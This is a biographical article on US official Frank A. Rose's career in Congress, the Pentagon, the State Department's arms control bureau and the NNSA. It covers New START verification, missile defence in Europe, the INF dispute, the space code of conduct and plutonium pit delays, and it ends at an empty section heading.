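# Frank A. Rose: A Career in Arms Control and Nuclear Security

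## Education and work in Congress and the Pentagon, 1994–2009

Frank A. Rose (born 1972) is an American national security official who has worked on nuclear weapons, missile defence and the military use of space for most of his thirty-year career. He led the State Department's arms control bureau from 2014 to 2017. From 2021 to 2024 he was second in command of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear warheads. He now runs a consultancy. Before these roles, he spent about fifteen years as a junior and then mid-level staff member in Congress, at a defence contractor and at the Pentagon.

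The dates below come from the Brookings Institution's CV, *Frank A. Rose*, which runs to 2018, and for later years from Rose's online résumé, *Work History*. The CV's one obvious error is that it leaves the end date open for the assistant secretary post. That appointment ended on 23 January 2017, according to the State Department's *Frank A. Rose* page.

| Dates | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| June 1994 – Dec 1995 | Legislative correspondent | Office of Senator John F. Kerry |
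| Jan 1996 – Aug 1998 | National security analyst | Science Applications International Corporation |
| Aug 1999 – Jan 2001 | Special assistant, Strategy and Threat Reduction | Department of Defense |
| Jan 2001 – Dec 2005 | Foreign affairs officer, International Security Policy | Department of Defense |
| Dec 2005 – Jan 2007 | Professional staff member | House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence |
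| Jan 2007 – June 2009 | Professional staff member | House Armed Services Committee |
| June 2009 – Dec 2014 | Deputy assistant secretary for space and defense policy | Department of State |
| Dec 2014 – Jan 2017 | Assistant secretary for arms control, verification and compliance | Department of State |
| July 2017 – March 2018 | Principal director and chief of government relations | The Aerospace Corporation |
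| March 2018 – July 2021 | Senior fellow, later also co-director of a research centre | Brookings Institution |
| Jan – June 2021 | Adjunct assistant professor | Georgetown University |
| Aug 2021 – April 2024 | Principal deputy administrator | NNSA |
| July 2024 – present | President | Chevalier Strategic Advisors |

### The vocabulary of the job

Arms control means agreements or shared rules that limit weapons or their use. The New START treaty, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each.

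Verification means using inspections, data exchanges and sensors to check what a state does under an agreement. Rose (2013) explained in *Testimony of Frank A. Rose*, given to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that New START had the two governments exchange data on their forces twice a year. Each could then send inspectors to the other's bases 18 times a year to confirm the figures.

After inspectors report their findings, a government must decide whether they amount to a breach. Its formal judgment on whether a state is keeping its commitments is called a compliance assessment. The main US example is an annual report to Congress, due each 15 April, on whether states are honouring the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and many other agreements. The main departments and the intelligence agencies must agree to its findings.

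Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. A government that can check its rival's warhead numbers, for instance, has less reason to build weapons based on a worst-case guess.

Missile defence consists of sensors and interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles. In the American system against long-range missiles, satellites warn of a launch, radars track the missile, and interceptors based in Alaska and California try to hit it in midcourse, while it coasts through space. The system had only nine interceptors in place when Lieutenant General Henry Obering, then director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, described it in the Arms Control Association's interview *Defending Missile Defense*.

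Missile defence can undermine strategic stability. A state that expects enemy interceptors to weaken its retaliation may build more missiles to overcome them. For that reason, Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Advocates of missile defence reply that a system sized to stop a few missiles from Iran or North Korea could do little against an arsenal as large as Russia's. Rose worked on missile defence or strategic stability in nearly every government job he held after 2001.

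### How the Senate confirms senior officials

Two of the posts in the table, assistant secretary of state and principal deputy administrator of the NNSA, required a Senate vote. *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the procedure. The president submits the nomination in writing, and the Senate refers it to the committee responsible for the department, which is Foreign Relations for the State Department and Armed Services for the NNSA. The committee reviews the nominee's financial disclosures and often sends written questions before it holds a hearing. In *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Frank A. Rose*, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked him, among other things, to account for the NNSA's repeated cost overruns on nuclear construction projects. A committee can then report the nomination favourably, unfavourably or without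 a recommendation, or it can take no action, which is more common than an unfavourable report.

Once a committee reports a nomination, it goes onto the Executive Calendar, and the majority leader usually decides when the full Senate takes it up. Confirmation needs only a majority of the senators voting, but reaching that vote is hard because Senate rules set no limit on debate. To end debate, the majority must file a cloture motion, wait until the second day of session after filing, win the cloture vote and then allow further debate. The Senate has made this easier twice. In November 2013 it lowered the threshold for cloture on executive nominations from three-fifths of the Senate to a majority of those voting, and in April 2019 it cut the maximum time for debate after cloture from 30 hours to two for most posts.

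An individual senator can still place a hold, which is a request to the party leader to delay a nomination. No Senate rule provides for holds, but they work because overriding one takes scarce floor time. Unless the Senate unanimously agrees to keep them, nominations still pending at the end of a session go back to the president, who must submit them again.

Rose has had both slow and quick Senate confirmations. The slow one began on 18 July 2013, when President Obama nominated him as assistant secretary. The Foreign Relations Committee approved him that October and again in February 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Confirms Frank Rose* (2015), probably because of the rule on returned nominations. The full Senate confirmed him only on 16 December 2014, in a batch that SpaceNews put at nearly 60 appointees. Republicans had blocked him, the trade publication ExchangeMonitor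 reported, because they doubted that the administration would make further nuclear cuts only by treaty. They objected to Obama's policy, and holding up the nominee gave them leverage over it. For most of those seventeen months a simple majority could have forced a vote, but this lower threshold did not by itself produce a quick decision.

President Biden sent Rose's second nomination to the Senate on 27 April 2021, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee the same day, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Deputy Nomination Sent to Senate* (2021). Rose appeared with three other nominees at a joint hearing on 27 May, which the committee lists as *Nominations--Hruby, Rose, Rosenblum, Maier* (2021). The committee approved him by voice vote, according to the Association of Defense Communities, and the full Senate did the same on 29 July.

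Since September 2025, a Senate majority has also been able to confirm nominees in groups. The Senate first adopts a resolution listing the nominees, then votes on the whole list. Cabinet members and federal judges with life tenure do not qualify. The list in one 2026 Senate roll call includes an assistant secretary of state, labour board members and an under secretary of agriculture.

### First jobs and a master's degree, 1994–1999

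Rose earned a bachelor's degree in history from American University in Washington. His CV and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Biography of Frank A. Rose* date the degree to 1994, while one online biography gives 1993.

In June 1994 Rose joined the office of John Kerry, then a Democratic senator for Massachusetts, as a legislative correspondent, a junior staff position. He did legislative research and drafted Kerry's letters to constituents. His résumé describes the subjects only as "numerous public policy issues", with no specific reference to arms control. The connection mattered later, at least formally, because Kerry was secretary of state by the time of Rose's 2013 nomination, and Rose thanked him for it at the hearing.

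Rose's first known defence job was at Science Applications International Corporation, a large government contractor, where he worked in the National Security Studies and Strategy Group in McLean, Virginia, from January 1996 to August 1998. He says he did research and tracked congressional activity on international security for several Pentagon clients, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Air Force, but he does not name any particular study.

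He then earned a master's in war studies, an academic subject that draws on history, politics and strategy, from King's College London in 1999. His CV gives only the degree's title and date, but the year between his jobs at the contractor and the Pentagon is consistent with a one-year British degree.

### The Pentagon, 1999–2005

In August 1999 Rose became special assistant to Edward L. Warner, the assistant secretary of defense for strategy and threat reduction. Warner was responsible for defense strategy and for ensuring that the Pentagon's budgets, forces and weapons purchases matched it, according to the Department of Defense's historical list of key officials (2026). A department reform plan had widened the assistant secretary's job by regrouping the policy office under three assistant secretaries. In 1998 the job took on the responsibilities of the abolished office for international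 security policy, whose work included arms control and countering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Rose was the assistant secretary's liaison to the Pentagon's public affairs and legislative affairs offices, on subjects ranging from nuclear strategy and missile defence to export controls and relations with the former Soviet states. The job was to explain policy to journalists and Congress, and it is not evidence that he made policy. Warner left in September 2000, and the department lists no successor.

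Rose held this post as a political appointee of the Clinton administration and his next one, under George W. Bush, as a civil servant. The government can fill political posts without open competition. Political appointees' duties may include advocating the administration's policies, and they normally leave with the president. After each presidential election, Congress publishes a list of positions open to such appointments, known as the Plum Book. The 2000 edition, *United States Government Policy and Supporting Positions*, covered more than 7,000. Civil servants normally compete for their jobs and stay when the White House changes hands. When Rose joined Brookings in 2018, its vice president Bruce Jones praised his "experience in both Republican and Democratic administrations" in the announcement *Frank A. Rose, Arms Control Expert, Joins Foreign Policy at Brookings*. That description is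 accurate, but Rose served in the Republican administration as a career employee, which does not indicate party loyalty.

The civil service post began in January 2001, and the CV places it in the office for international security policy. The Pentagon did not formally re-establish that office until July 2001, so the office must have had its older name during Rose's first months. The CV gives his title as "foreign affairs officer", *Statement of Frank A. Rose* (Rose, 2021) gives "foreign affairs specialist", and other biographies give "policy advisor". The CV ends his Pentagon years in December 2005, while the Lowy Institute's *Frank A. Rose* page ends them in 2006.

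He arrived during a major expansion of missile defence. In December 2001 the Bush administration announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's first defence budget sought to raise missile defence funding from $5.3 billion to $8.3 billion, and Congress approved $7.8 billion. A policy statement reproduced by SpaceNews directed the Pentagon to work with the State Department to promote missile defence cooperation with allies, including through NATO. Rose describes himself as the lead working-level official for that cooperation with NATO.

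He also worked with British and Danish officials on upgrading two American early-warning radars, at Fylingdales in England and Thule in Greenland. The interceptors relied heavily on Cobra Dane, a radar in the Aleutian Islands that permanently faces west, so it was well placed to track a missile from North Korea but could not track one from the Middle East. The United States therefore asked Britain and Denmark for permission to upgrade the radars on their territory, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Rose's résumé is the only source for his role in the project.

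These radars were to serve a system that was still rudimentary. In the National Defense University paper *Deploying Missile Defense*, Bunn (2004) called the capability due that October "modest, limited, and not completely proven".

Rose received three Pentagon awards: the Exceptional Public Service Award in 2001, the Office of the Secretary of Defense Award for Excellence in 2002 and its Medal for Exceptional Civilian Service in 2005. His official biographies give no reasons for them.

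### The House committees, 2005–2009

Rose returned to Congress in December 2005 as a professional staff member of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Committee staff study programmes and budgets and prepare members to question officials. Rose covered military intelligence programmes, counter-narcotics, and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Much of the committee's work is secret, and he lists his duties but no specific inquiries or results.

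In January 2007 Rose moved to the House Armed Services Committee, which writes the annual bill authorising defence programmes, and worked for its Strategic Forces Subcommittee. In the U.S. Strategic Command's record of *House Armed Services Subcommittee, Strategic Forces Subcommittee Testimony* (2008), the subcommittee's chair, the California Democrat Ellen Tauscher, described its jurisdiction as nuclear weapons, missile defence, intelligence and military space. Rose says he was the lead staff member for missile defence policy, programmes and budgets. The printed hearings support his account of the subject but don't confirm that he was the lead. They list him and a colleague, Kari Bingen, with the same title at the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Missile Defense Programs* (2008), held in March 2007, at the following year's budget hearing, *Fiscal Year 2009 National Defense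 Authorization Act* (2008), and at a February 2009 session on *The Future of Missile Defense Testing* (2010).

The subcommittee was cutting missile defence at the time. In 2007 it cut $764 million, or 8.6 per cent, from the $8.9 billion Bush requested for the Missile Defense Agency, according to Via Satellite's *ABL Loses $400 Million, Euro Site $160 Million; But Rescue In Works* (2007). Most of the money came from an aircraft-mounted laser and a planned interceptor site in Europe. The subcommittee made further cuts the next year but increased funding for established systems such as the Navy's Aegis, according to Defense Daily's *Authorization Bill Written By House Panel Cuts $719 Million From Missile Defense*. Members made these decisions, and no public record shows what Rose advised.

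In October 2010, Rose recalled that Democrats in Congress had asked whether the Bush plan dealt first with the existing threat, which he identified as Iran's short- and medium-range missiles (Atlantic Council, *Transcript*, 2010). They had not necessarily objected, he said, to defending Europe against a possible future threat. When he spoke, Rose was a deputy assistant secretary of state, and Tauscher, now an under secretary in the same department, was his boss again.

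## Arms control, missile defence and space at the State Department, 2009–2017

Rose spent seven and a half years at the State Department, all of them in its arms control bureau. He joined in June 2009 as a deputy assistant secretary, one rank below the bureau's head, and became its head in December 2014. According to the host's summary at the start of Rose's *2010 Space Symposium* speech (2010), as deputy he advised senior officials on missile defence, military space policy, defence purchases and conventional arms control, and was the department's liaison to the intelligence agencies.

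### The AVC Bureau

The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC) began as an office for checking other states' conduct. Congress authorised an assistant secretary for verification and compliance in November 1999, and the department set up the bureau that December, according to the U.S. State Department's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance*. A 2010 reorganisation also made the bureau responsible for negotiating new agreements, and the bureau took the AVC name that October.

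At his confirmation hearing in September 2013, Rose defended having one bureau both negotiate treaties and assess compliance with them. He said many of the bureau's staff had served as inspectors under earlier treaties and some were now drafting new ones, so agreements included verification measures from the start. He didn't mention that an office that negotiates a treaty has a stake in reporting that it works. A rule requiring other agencies to agree to compliance findings partly guards against this.

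The bureau's responsibilities went well beyond treaties with Russia. It helped fund the international network of sensors that located North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006, 2009 and 2013. It also used a small fund for new verification technology as seed money to interest agencies with larger budgets. When Rose testified, the bureau was overseeing the American mission to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which was working out how to destroy Syria's chemical arsenal.

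### New START, from data exchange to annual report

New START is an example of how the parts of the bureau's work were connected. The United States and Russia signed the treaty in 2010, and it gave each side until 2018 to come down to the limit of 1,550 warheads. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their forces. Between exchanges, each government notified the other when, for example, it moved bombers, flight-tested a missile or introduced a new type of weapon. Inspectors compared what they found at the bases with what the other government had declared. Each side also had to exhibit any new strategic weapon so that the other could examine its design.

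The two governments took disagreements to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Both raised questions there in 2013, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2014). The United States reviewed Russia's complaints and concluded that its own conduct complied.

The results went to Congress in an annual report on New START alone and in the compliance report, which Rose said he had overseen for four years as deputy. Rose Gottemoeller, who preceded Frank Rose as assistant secretary and was then his superior as under secretary, told a House hearing that the State Department drafts the compliance report with contributions from the Defense Department and advice from the Department of Energy (Gottemoeller, 2015).

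Rose told senators that the report had gone to Congress in each of those four years but admitted that meeting the 15 April deadline had been "a challenge". He promised a more efficient process. He was still the deputy responsible for the next edition, which came out in July 2014.

The report also assesses US compliance, but less thoroughly. The 2014 edition found the United States in compliance with all its obligations, even though the country, like Russia, had missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for destroying its stockpile. The Arms Control Association's *No Evidence of INF Treaty Violation in 2013 Compliance Report* noted that the 2013 edition had avoided the issue by saying only that work "continues".

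Verification under New START ended years before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspections would have given Washington firmer evidence of whether it did.

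New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed one five-year extension, which the Biden administration had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would stay within the limits as long as Washington did.

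Thomas DiNanno, the current under secretary for arms control, argues that New START had outlived its use. In DiNanno (2026), *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, he correctly told senators that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did not cover China. He also said that it enabled China's nuclear build-up, which is much harder to establish, because neither the treaty nor its expiry placed limits on China. Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that if the United States starts adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could do the same faster.

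Six months after the expiry, the two governments were still not discussing a replacement, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). By November 2026, Trump was seeking a three-way treaty, but China, with a much smaller arsenal, was resisting, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

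### Missile defence bases in Europe

In September 2009, three months after Rose arrived, President Obama announced the European Phased Adaptive Approach, a new plan for defending Europe against missiles from the Middle East. The plan was to add better equipment in four phases. It relied partly on Navy ships in the Mediterranean but also needed a radar in Turkey and interceptor sites in Romania and Poland, and all three governments had to agree to host them. The Romanian agreement dates from 13 September 2011 and took effect that December (U.S. State Department, *Agreement Between the United States of America and Romania*, 2011).

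In a speech to European diplomats in Vienna, *Reinforcing Stability Through Missile Defense* (2012), Rose said it had been his responsibility to "negotiate the details" of all three agreements. At his confirmation hearing a year later, he gave the credit to the bureau.

Other sources support part of the claim. SpaceNews described Rose as the department's point person on missile defence, and he was the only State Department witness at a 2010 U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the plan, alongside three from the Pentagon. But his superior announced the Romanian site, in Tauscher (2011), *Announcement of Missile Defense Site in Romania*. Romania's Ministry of National Defence announced its highest award to James Miller of the Pentagon for work on carrying out the agreement, and listed Rose among those attending the meeting. Rose probably led on the details for the State Department, but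 more senior officials and the Pentagon also had large parts in the talks. No independent source shows which terms he settled.

Russia feared that the system would eventually weaken its nuclear deterrent. Rose replied that it was meant to counter threats from outside Europe and that Russia could see this for itself by cooperating. He proposed that NATO and Russia share missile-tracking data and plan operations together at joint centres.

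Russia asked for a legal guarantee, backed by technical criteria that would have restricted what the United States could build and where. Rose refused, arguing that such limits could also weaken defences against Iran and North Korea. He specifically ruled out restrictions on where the Navy could send its missile defence ships. Russia also proposed a "sectoral" system, in which it and NATO would each cover part of the continent. Rose rejected this too, because NATO could not hand the defence of its members to an outsider. He instead offered a political statement that the defences were not directed at Russia.

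The United States and Russia disagreed about more than the wording of a guarantee. Rose could truthfully say that the interceptors of 2012 posed no threat to Russia's arsenal, but Russia was concerned about later ones, and the plan's stated aims included better protection of the United States against intercontinental missiles from the Middle East. An American promise that did not limit future interceptors could not address that concern, and the two sides never agreed on a joint system.

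Rose was in Romania in May 2016 for the inauguration of the missile defence site at Deveselu. According to the U.S. Defense Department, he said there that the site in Poland should be ready in about 2018. The Polish site formally opened in November 2024.

### The INF finding and the wait for confirmation

The compliance report's most serious finding in Rose's time concerned the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed about 2,600 missiles under it by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence to monitor the other.

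In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated its INF Treaty obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile of the prohibited range. Russia had tested the missile as early as 2008, according to press accounts in ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Concludes Russia Violated INF Treaty* (2014). The administration told Congress of its evidence in late 2011, began raising the matter with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. The 2013 compliance report, also published during Rose's tenure, contained no such finding.

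A formal accusation needs agreement among several agencies, and a government may hold one back while it tries to settle the matter privately. Republicans thought the administration had been too slow to accuse Russia. Outsiders could not judge the case from the public finding because it omitted the type of missile, the number of tests and their location. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.: Russian INF Treaty Breach Persists* pointed out that the 2015 and 2016 editions also left out these details.

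The dispute helped delay Rose's promotion. The Arms Control Association reported that Senator Marco Rubio of Florida and other Republicans held up the nomination over the administration's response to Russia and future nuclear cuts. Rubio and Senator James Risch had already persuaded the Foreign Relations Committee to postpone a vote on Rose and Gottemoeller, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Senate Committee Pushes Back Two Nonpro Nominee Votes* (2014). In March 2014 they and Senator John Cornyn promised to raise their objections "on every relevant nominee".

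Gottemoeller became under secretary that month, which left the bureau without a confirmed head until December. The July finding was the public accusation against Russia that the senators had wanted, but the nomination waited another five months. On 13 December the Senate voted 52–41 to take it up, with every Democrat present in favour and every Republican present against. The Senate voted 54–39 to end debate on 15 December and confirmed Rose by voice vote the next day. He took office on 18 December.

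As assistant secretary, Rose helped to present the American response. In November 2015 he said that the United States was considering "economic and military responses", including sanctions, and would ensure that Russia gained no advantage from the missile, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Considering 'Economic and Military Responses' to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2015). But Gottemoeller and a Pentagon official, Brian McKeon, explained the policy to the House that December. Reif wrote in *U.S. Broadens Response on INF Treaty* (2016) that the administration appeared by then to have chosen a broad military response to Russian behaviour over measures specific to the missile. There is no public evidence of what Rose advised.

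None of this brought Russia back into compliance. The 2016 report found that Russia was still in violation, although officials did not believe it had yet deployed the missile. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in August 2019.

### A code of conduct for space

Rose wanted norms of behaviour in space. The European Union had begun work on a code of conduct in 2008, and he was the department's lead official on it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Code of Conduct*, he called the European draft "highly consistent" with American aims. The Pentagon was more cautious. Breaking Defense (2011) reported that its Joint Staff had studied the text and that a senior defence official said there were "some changes we'd still like to make". In January 2012 the United States decided to join talks on an international version without adopting the European text as it stood.

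The fullest account of what the code asked is the European External Action Service's *Draft International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2014). States that signed up would:

- refrain from damaging or destroying objects in space, except for safety, to reduce debris or in self-defence, and even then create as little debris as possible;
- warn others of launches, risky manoeuvres, likely collisions and dangerous re-entries;
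- share information every year on their space policies, including military ones that affect safety;
- consult any state that believed their activities broke the code and put it at risk.

The code was voluntary and carried no penalties. In a speech quoted in NASA Watch's *State Department*, Rose argued that its value lay in helping to avoid collisions and "call out irresponsible behavior".

Russia and China preferred a binding treaty against placing weapons in space, which they had first proposed in 2008. Rose explained his opposition at a workshop in Beijing in late 2015, as The Washington Times reported in *U.S. opposes China-Russia space arms treaty* (2015). He said the most pressing threat to satellites came from weapons on the ground, which states had already tested. The proposed treaty did not deal with tests of those weapons and had no provisions for verification. In a speech that Space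 Daily published as *Continuing Progress on Ensuring the Long Term Sustainability and Security*, Rose also noted that a United Nations expert group under a Russian chairman had endorsed voluntary measures, including a code, in 2013.

A voluntary code also suited the United States because it left American forces free to act. Rose said in 2012 that Washington would not join any code that limited its right to self-defence, its intelligence programmes or its missile defences, according to RTTNews' *US Not To Sign Code Of Conduct For Space If It Restricts*. These conditions reassured the Pentagon but gave other governments reason to ask how much the code would restrain the strongest military power supporting it.

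Opposition prevented the negotiations that the European Union had announced for July 2015 at the United Nations in New York. Delegations from 109 states attended, but they changed the agenda at the start to allow only discussions, according to the chairman's summary, Marchisio (2015), *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*. Many held that negotiations needed a United Nations mandate.

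Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst who supported the code, blamed Russia and China in Arms Control Wonk's *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (2015). He wrote that they had won the backing of Brazil, India, South Africa and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Some of these governments argued that the self-defence exception would open the way to weapons in space. Krepon thought this a pretext for delay, since the United Nations Charter already recognises the right to self-defence. But he agreed that the Europeans had written the first drafts without consulting enough countries, an objection that China, India, South Africa and Brazil had all raised, according to E-International Relations. The European Union held three rounds of consultations in 2013 and 2014, which reached more than 80 states, but by then a draft already existed.

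In January 2016 Mallory Stewart, one of Rose's deputies, publicly called the space code process "unsuccessful". She said governments could not agree on what counted as a space weapon or a peaceful use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'* (2016). Stewart did not rule out a later treaty if states could first agree on definitions and a way to verify it.

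Governments still disagree about how to control weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a US-Japanese draft resolution on space weapons in the Security Council, and a Russian alternative failed the next month with seven votes in favour, according to Global Issues' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council* (2024). The United States has opposed the treaty proposed by Russia and China under both Democratic and Republican administrations. Trump's nominee for the Pentagon's top space policy post restated that opposition in October 2025, Mesch (2025) reported in *Space policy ASD nominee opposes Russia and China's treaty proposal*.

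### Priorities as assistant secretary, and the end of the post

Rose's promotion widened his responsibilities, but he continued to work on the subjects he had handled as deputy. Four months after taking over, he gave the speech *Using Diplomacy to Advance the Long-term Sustainability and Security* (Rose, 2015) at a space industry conference in Colorado. His trip to Europe that November included talks on space and missile defence and a meeting of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of governments studying how inspectors could confirm the dismantling of warheads. The group was preparing for treaties that nobody was then negotiating. Existing agreements such as New START mainly limited deployed weapons and did not require inspectors to watch a warhead being taken apart.

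In March 2016, when relations were poor and the INF dispute was unresolved, Rose said that the United States and Russia would inevitably resume talks on strategic stability, according to ExchangeMonitor's *State Dept. Official Foresees Future Strategic Stability Talks with Russia* (2016). When he left office in January 2017, no successor to New START was under negotiation.

Rose's old post of assistant secretary no longer exists. The department renamed AVC the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, and in July 2025 Secretary of State Rubio, who as a senator had held up Rose's nomination, merged it with the nonproliferation bureau. DiNanno, who had been acting head of Rose's former bureau in Trump's first term, told senators that the two offices had often been at odds and now worked together. An assistant secretary for arms control and nonproliferation leads the merged bureau.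 Diplomacy on space security, which Rose had handled together with arms control since 2009, has moved to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats.

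## Second in command at the National Nuclear Security Administration, 2021–2024

In August 2021, after four and a half years outside government, Rose became principal deputy administrator of the NNSA, the agency that builds and maintains U.S. nuclear weapons. He had previously worked at the State Department on agreements to limit weapons.

### What the NNSA does

The NNSA is responsible for US nuclear warheads, for programmes that keep nuclear material away from other states and terrorists, and for the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Private contractors run its sites day to day, as AllGov's *National Nuclear Security Administration* explains. The sites include three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. The agency's federal staff mainly plan, pay for and supervise the contractors' work. Congress gave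 the NNSA $24.1 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, including $19.1 billion for weapons, according to the agency's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025).

Congress and the Clinton administration created the agency in 2000, after spying scandals at the Department of Energy's laboratories. They left it inside the department but made it "semi-autonomous". The NNSA's administrator is also an under secretary of energy and takes orders only from the energy secretary or deputy secretary. The administrator also controls some functions that the rest of the department performs for itself.

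The Pentagon also has considerable influence through the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence officials sit with the NNSA's administrator. The council decides what the armed forces need, but the money comes from the Energy Department's budget. This arrangement can cause conflict between senior officials. In November 2020 the administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, abruptly resigned after reported conflicts with the energy secretary over the agency's budget, according to *DOE Nuclear Security Leadership Falling Into Place* (Peterson, 2021).

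### The deputy's job and the route to it

The law largely lets the administrator decide the principal deputy's duties. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Rose said he would be the administrator's "alter ego". He expected to handle the agency's internal workings, its budget and its dealings with the rest of the department, so that the administrator could concentrate on strategy and outside relations. He would also stand in when the administrator was away. He expected only to support the Navy's reactor programme, because it has its own deputy administrator.

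The administrator was Jill Hruby, an engineer who had spent more than thirty years at Sandia, finally as its director. Rose had never worked at a weapons laboratory, but he knew Congress, the Pentagon and the State Department.

The White House announced its choice of Rose on 22 April 2021. ExchangeMonitor reported that the previous deputy, William Bookless, had resigned on inauguration day and that David Huizenga, a career official, had been filling in. According to the Department of Energy's *Frank A. Rose sworn in as Principal Deputy Administrator* (2021), Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm swore Rose in on 2 August, four days after the Senate confirmed him.

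In most of his written answers to the committee, Rose promised to study a problem or support the administrator, as nominees normally do. A few answers were specific enough to compare with later events.

### Plutonium pits

A plutonium pit is the core of a nuclear warhead. Conventional explosives compress it to start the nuclear explosion. The United States made pits in large numbers at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado until 1989. Los Alamos made 31 for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*. When Rose answered the committee's questions, the country was not making any for the stockpile.

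The plan, adopted in 2018, was to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the NNSA would convert an abandoned project for a nuclear fuel plant. Congress set legal deadlines of 2026 for making 30 a year at Los Alamos and 2030 for making 80 a year in total.

Rose told the committee that Los Alamos was "on track" to make 30 pits a year in 2026, and promised to focus on making sure it did. That April, however, Peterson noted that an independent assessment had seriously questioned whether Congress's production goals were feasible.

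The NNSA pushed back its target date for making 30 pits at Los Alamos while Rose was in office. *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL* (2025), a table by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog that opposes the programme, compares successive editions of the agency's plans. In the March 2022 plan, the date was still 2026. A year later, the agency had moved it to the end of 2030, and even then it estimated only a 50 per cent chance of making 30 pits in any given year.

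In 2021 Rose blamed the NNSA's earlier construction failures partly on poorly defined requirements and bad estimates, and promised rigorous cost estimating. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NNSA had neither a comprehensive schedule nor an adequate cost estimate for restoring plutonium pit production, probably the agency's largest investment in weapons production to date. GAO put the total at $18 billion to $24 billion or more, according to Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits*, which also reported that officials had told Congress they would miss the 2030 deadline.

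The first pit fit for the stockpile was also delayed. The Department of Energy's *Los Alamos Pit-Production Status and Plans* (2023) scheduled it for the second half of 2024, largely because a plant in Kansas City needed time to make newly designed components. Los Alamos finished one such pit between October 2023 and October 2025 and announced no others in that period, according to The Washington Times (2025).

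Rose bears limited responsibility for the delay. Another deputy administrator, Marvin Adams, ran the weapons programmes from 2022, and the problems in equipping Los Alamos went back years. But Rose himself answered "on track" when asked directly, and he did not mention the doubts about the schedule.

Los Alamos has since made progress. Its director, Thom Mason, has said that the laboratory is working towards 30 pits a year in 2028, and in January 2026 one of his deputies said it was ahead of that schedule, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 4*. In April Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that production had "just begun", Salem (2026) reported in *EnergySec*. By November the laboratory was reporting that output had outpaced its initial target, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 43*. This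 does not establish that Los Alamos has reached 30 a year, and the NNSA, citing classification, has declined to say whether it met the legal requirement.

The government has raised its goals. In a February 2026 memo, the NNSA's head of weapons programmes called for a sustained rate of at least 60 pits a year at Los Alamos, according to an article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group. Wright wants 80 a year by 2030. The Savannah River plant is due for completion in September 2035, at a cost of more than $22 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Los Alamos would therefore have to make almost all 80 by itself.

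How much the delay matters depends partly on how long existing pits last. In August 2026 the NNSA released a summary of a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. The study found that pits are ageing slowly, which weakens the case for replacing old ones quickly. It has less bearing on the need for new pits in new warheads such as the W87-1.

### Buildings, uranium and testing

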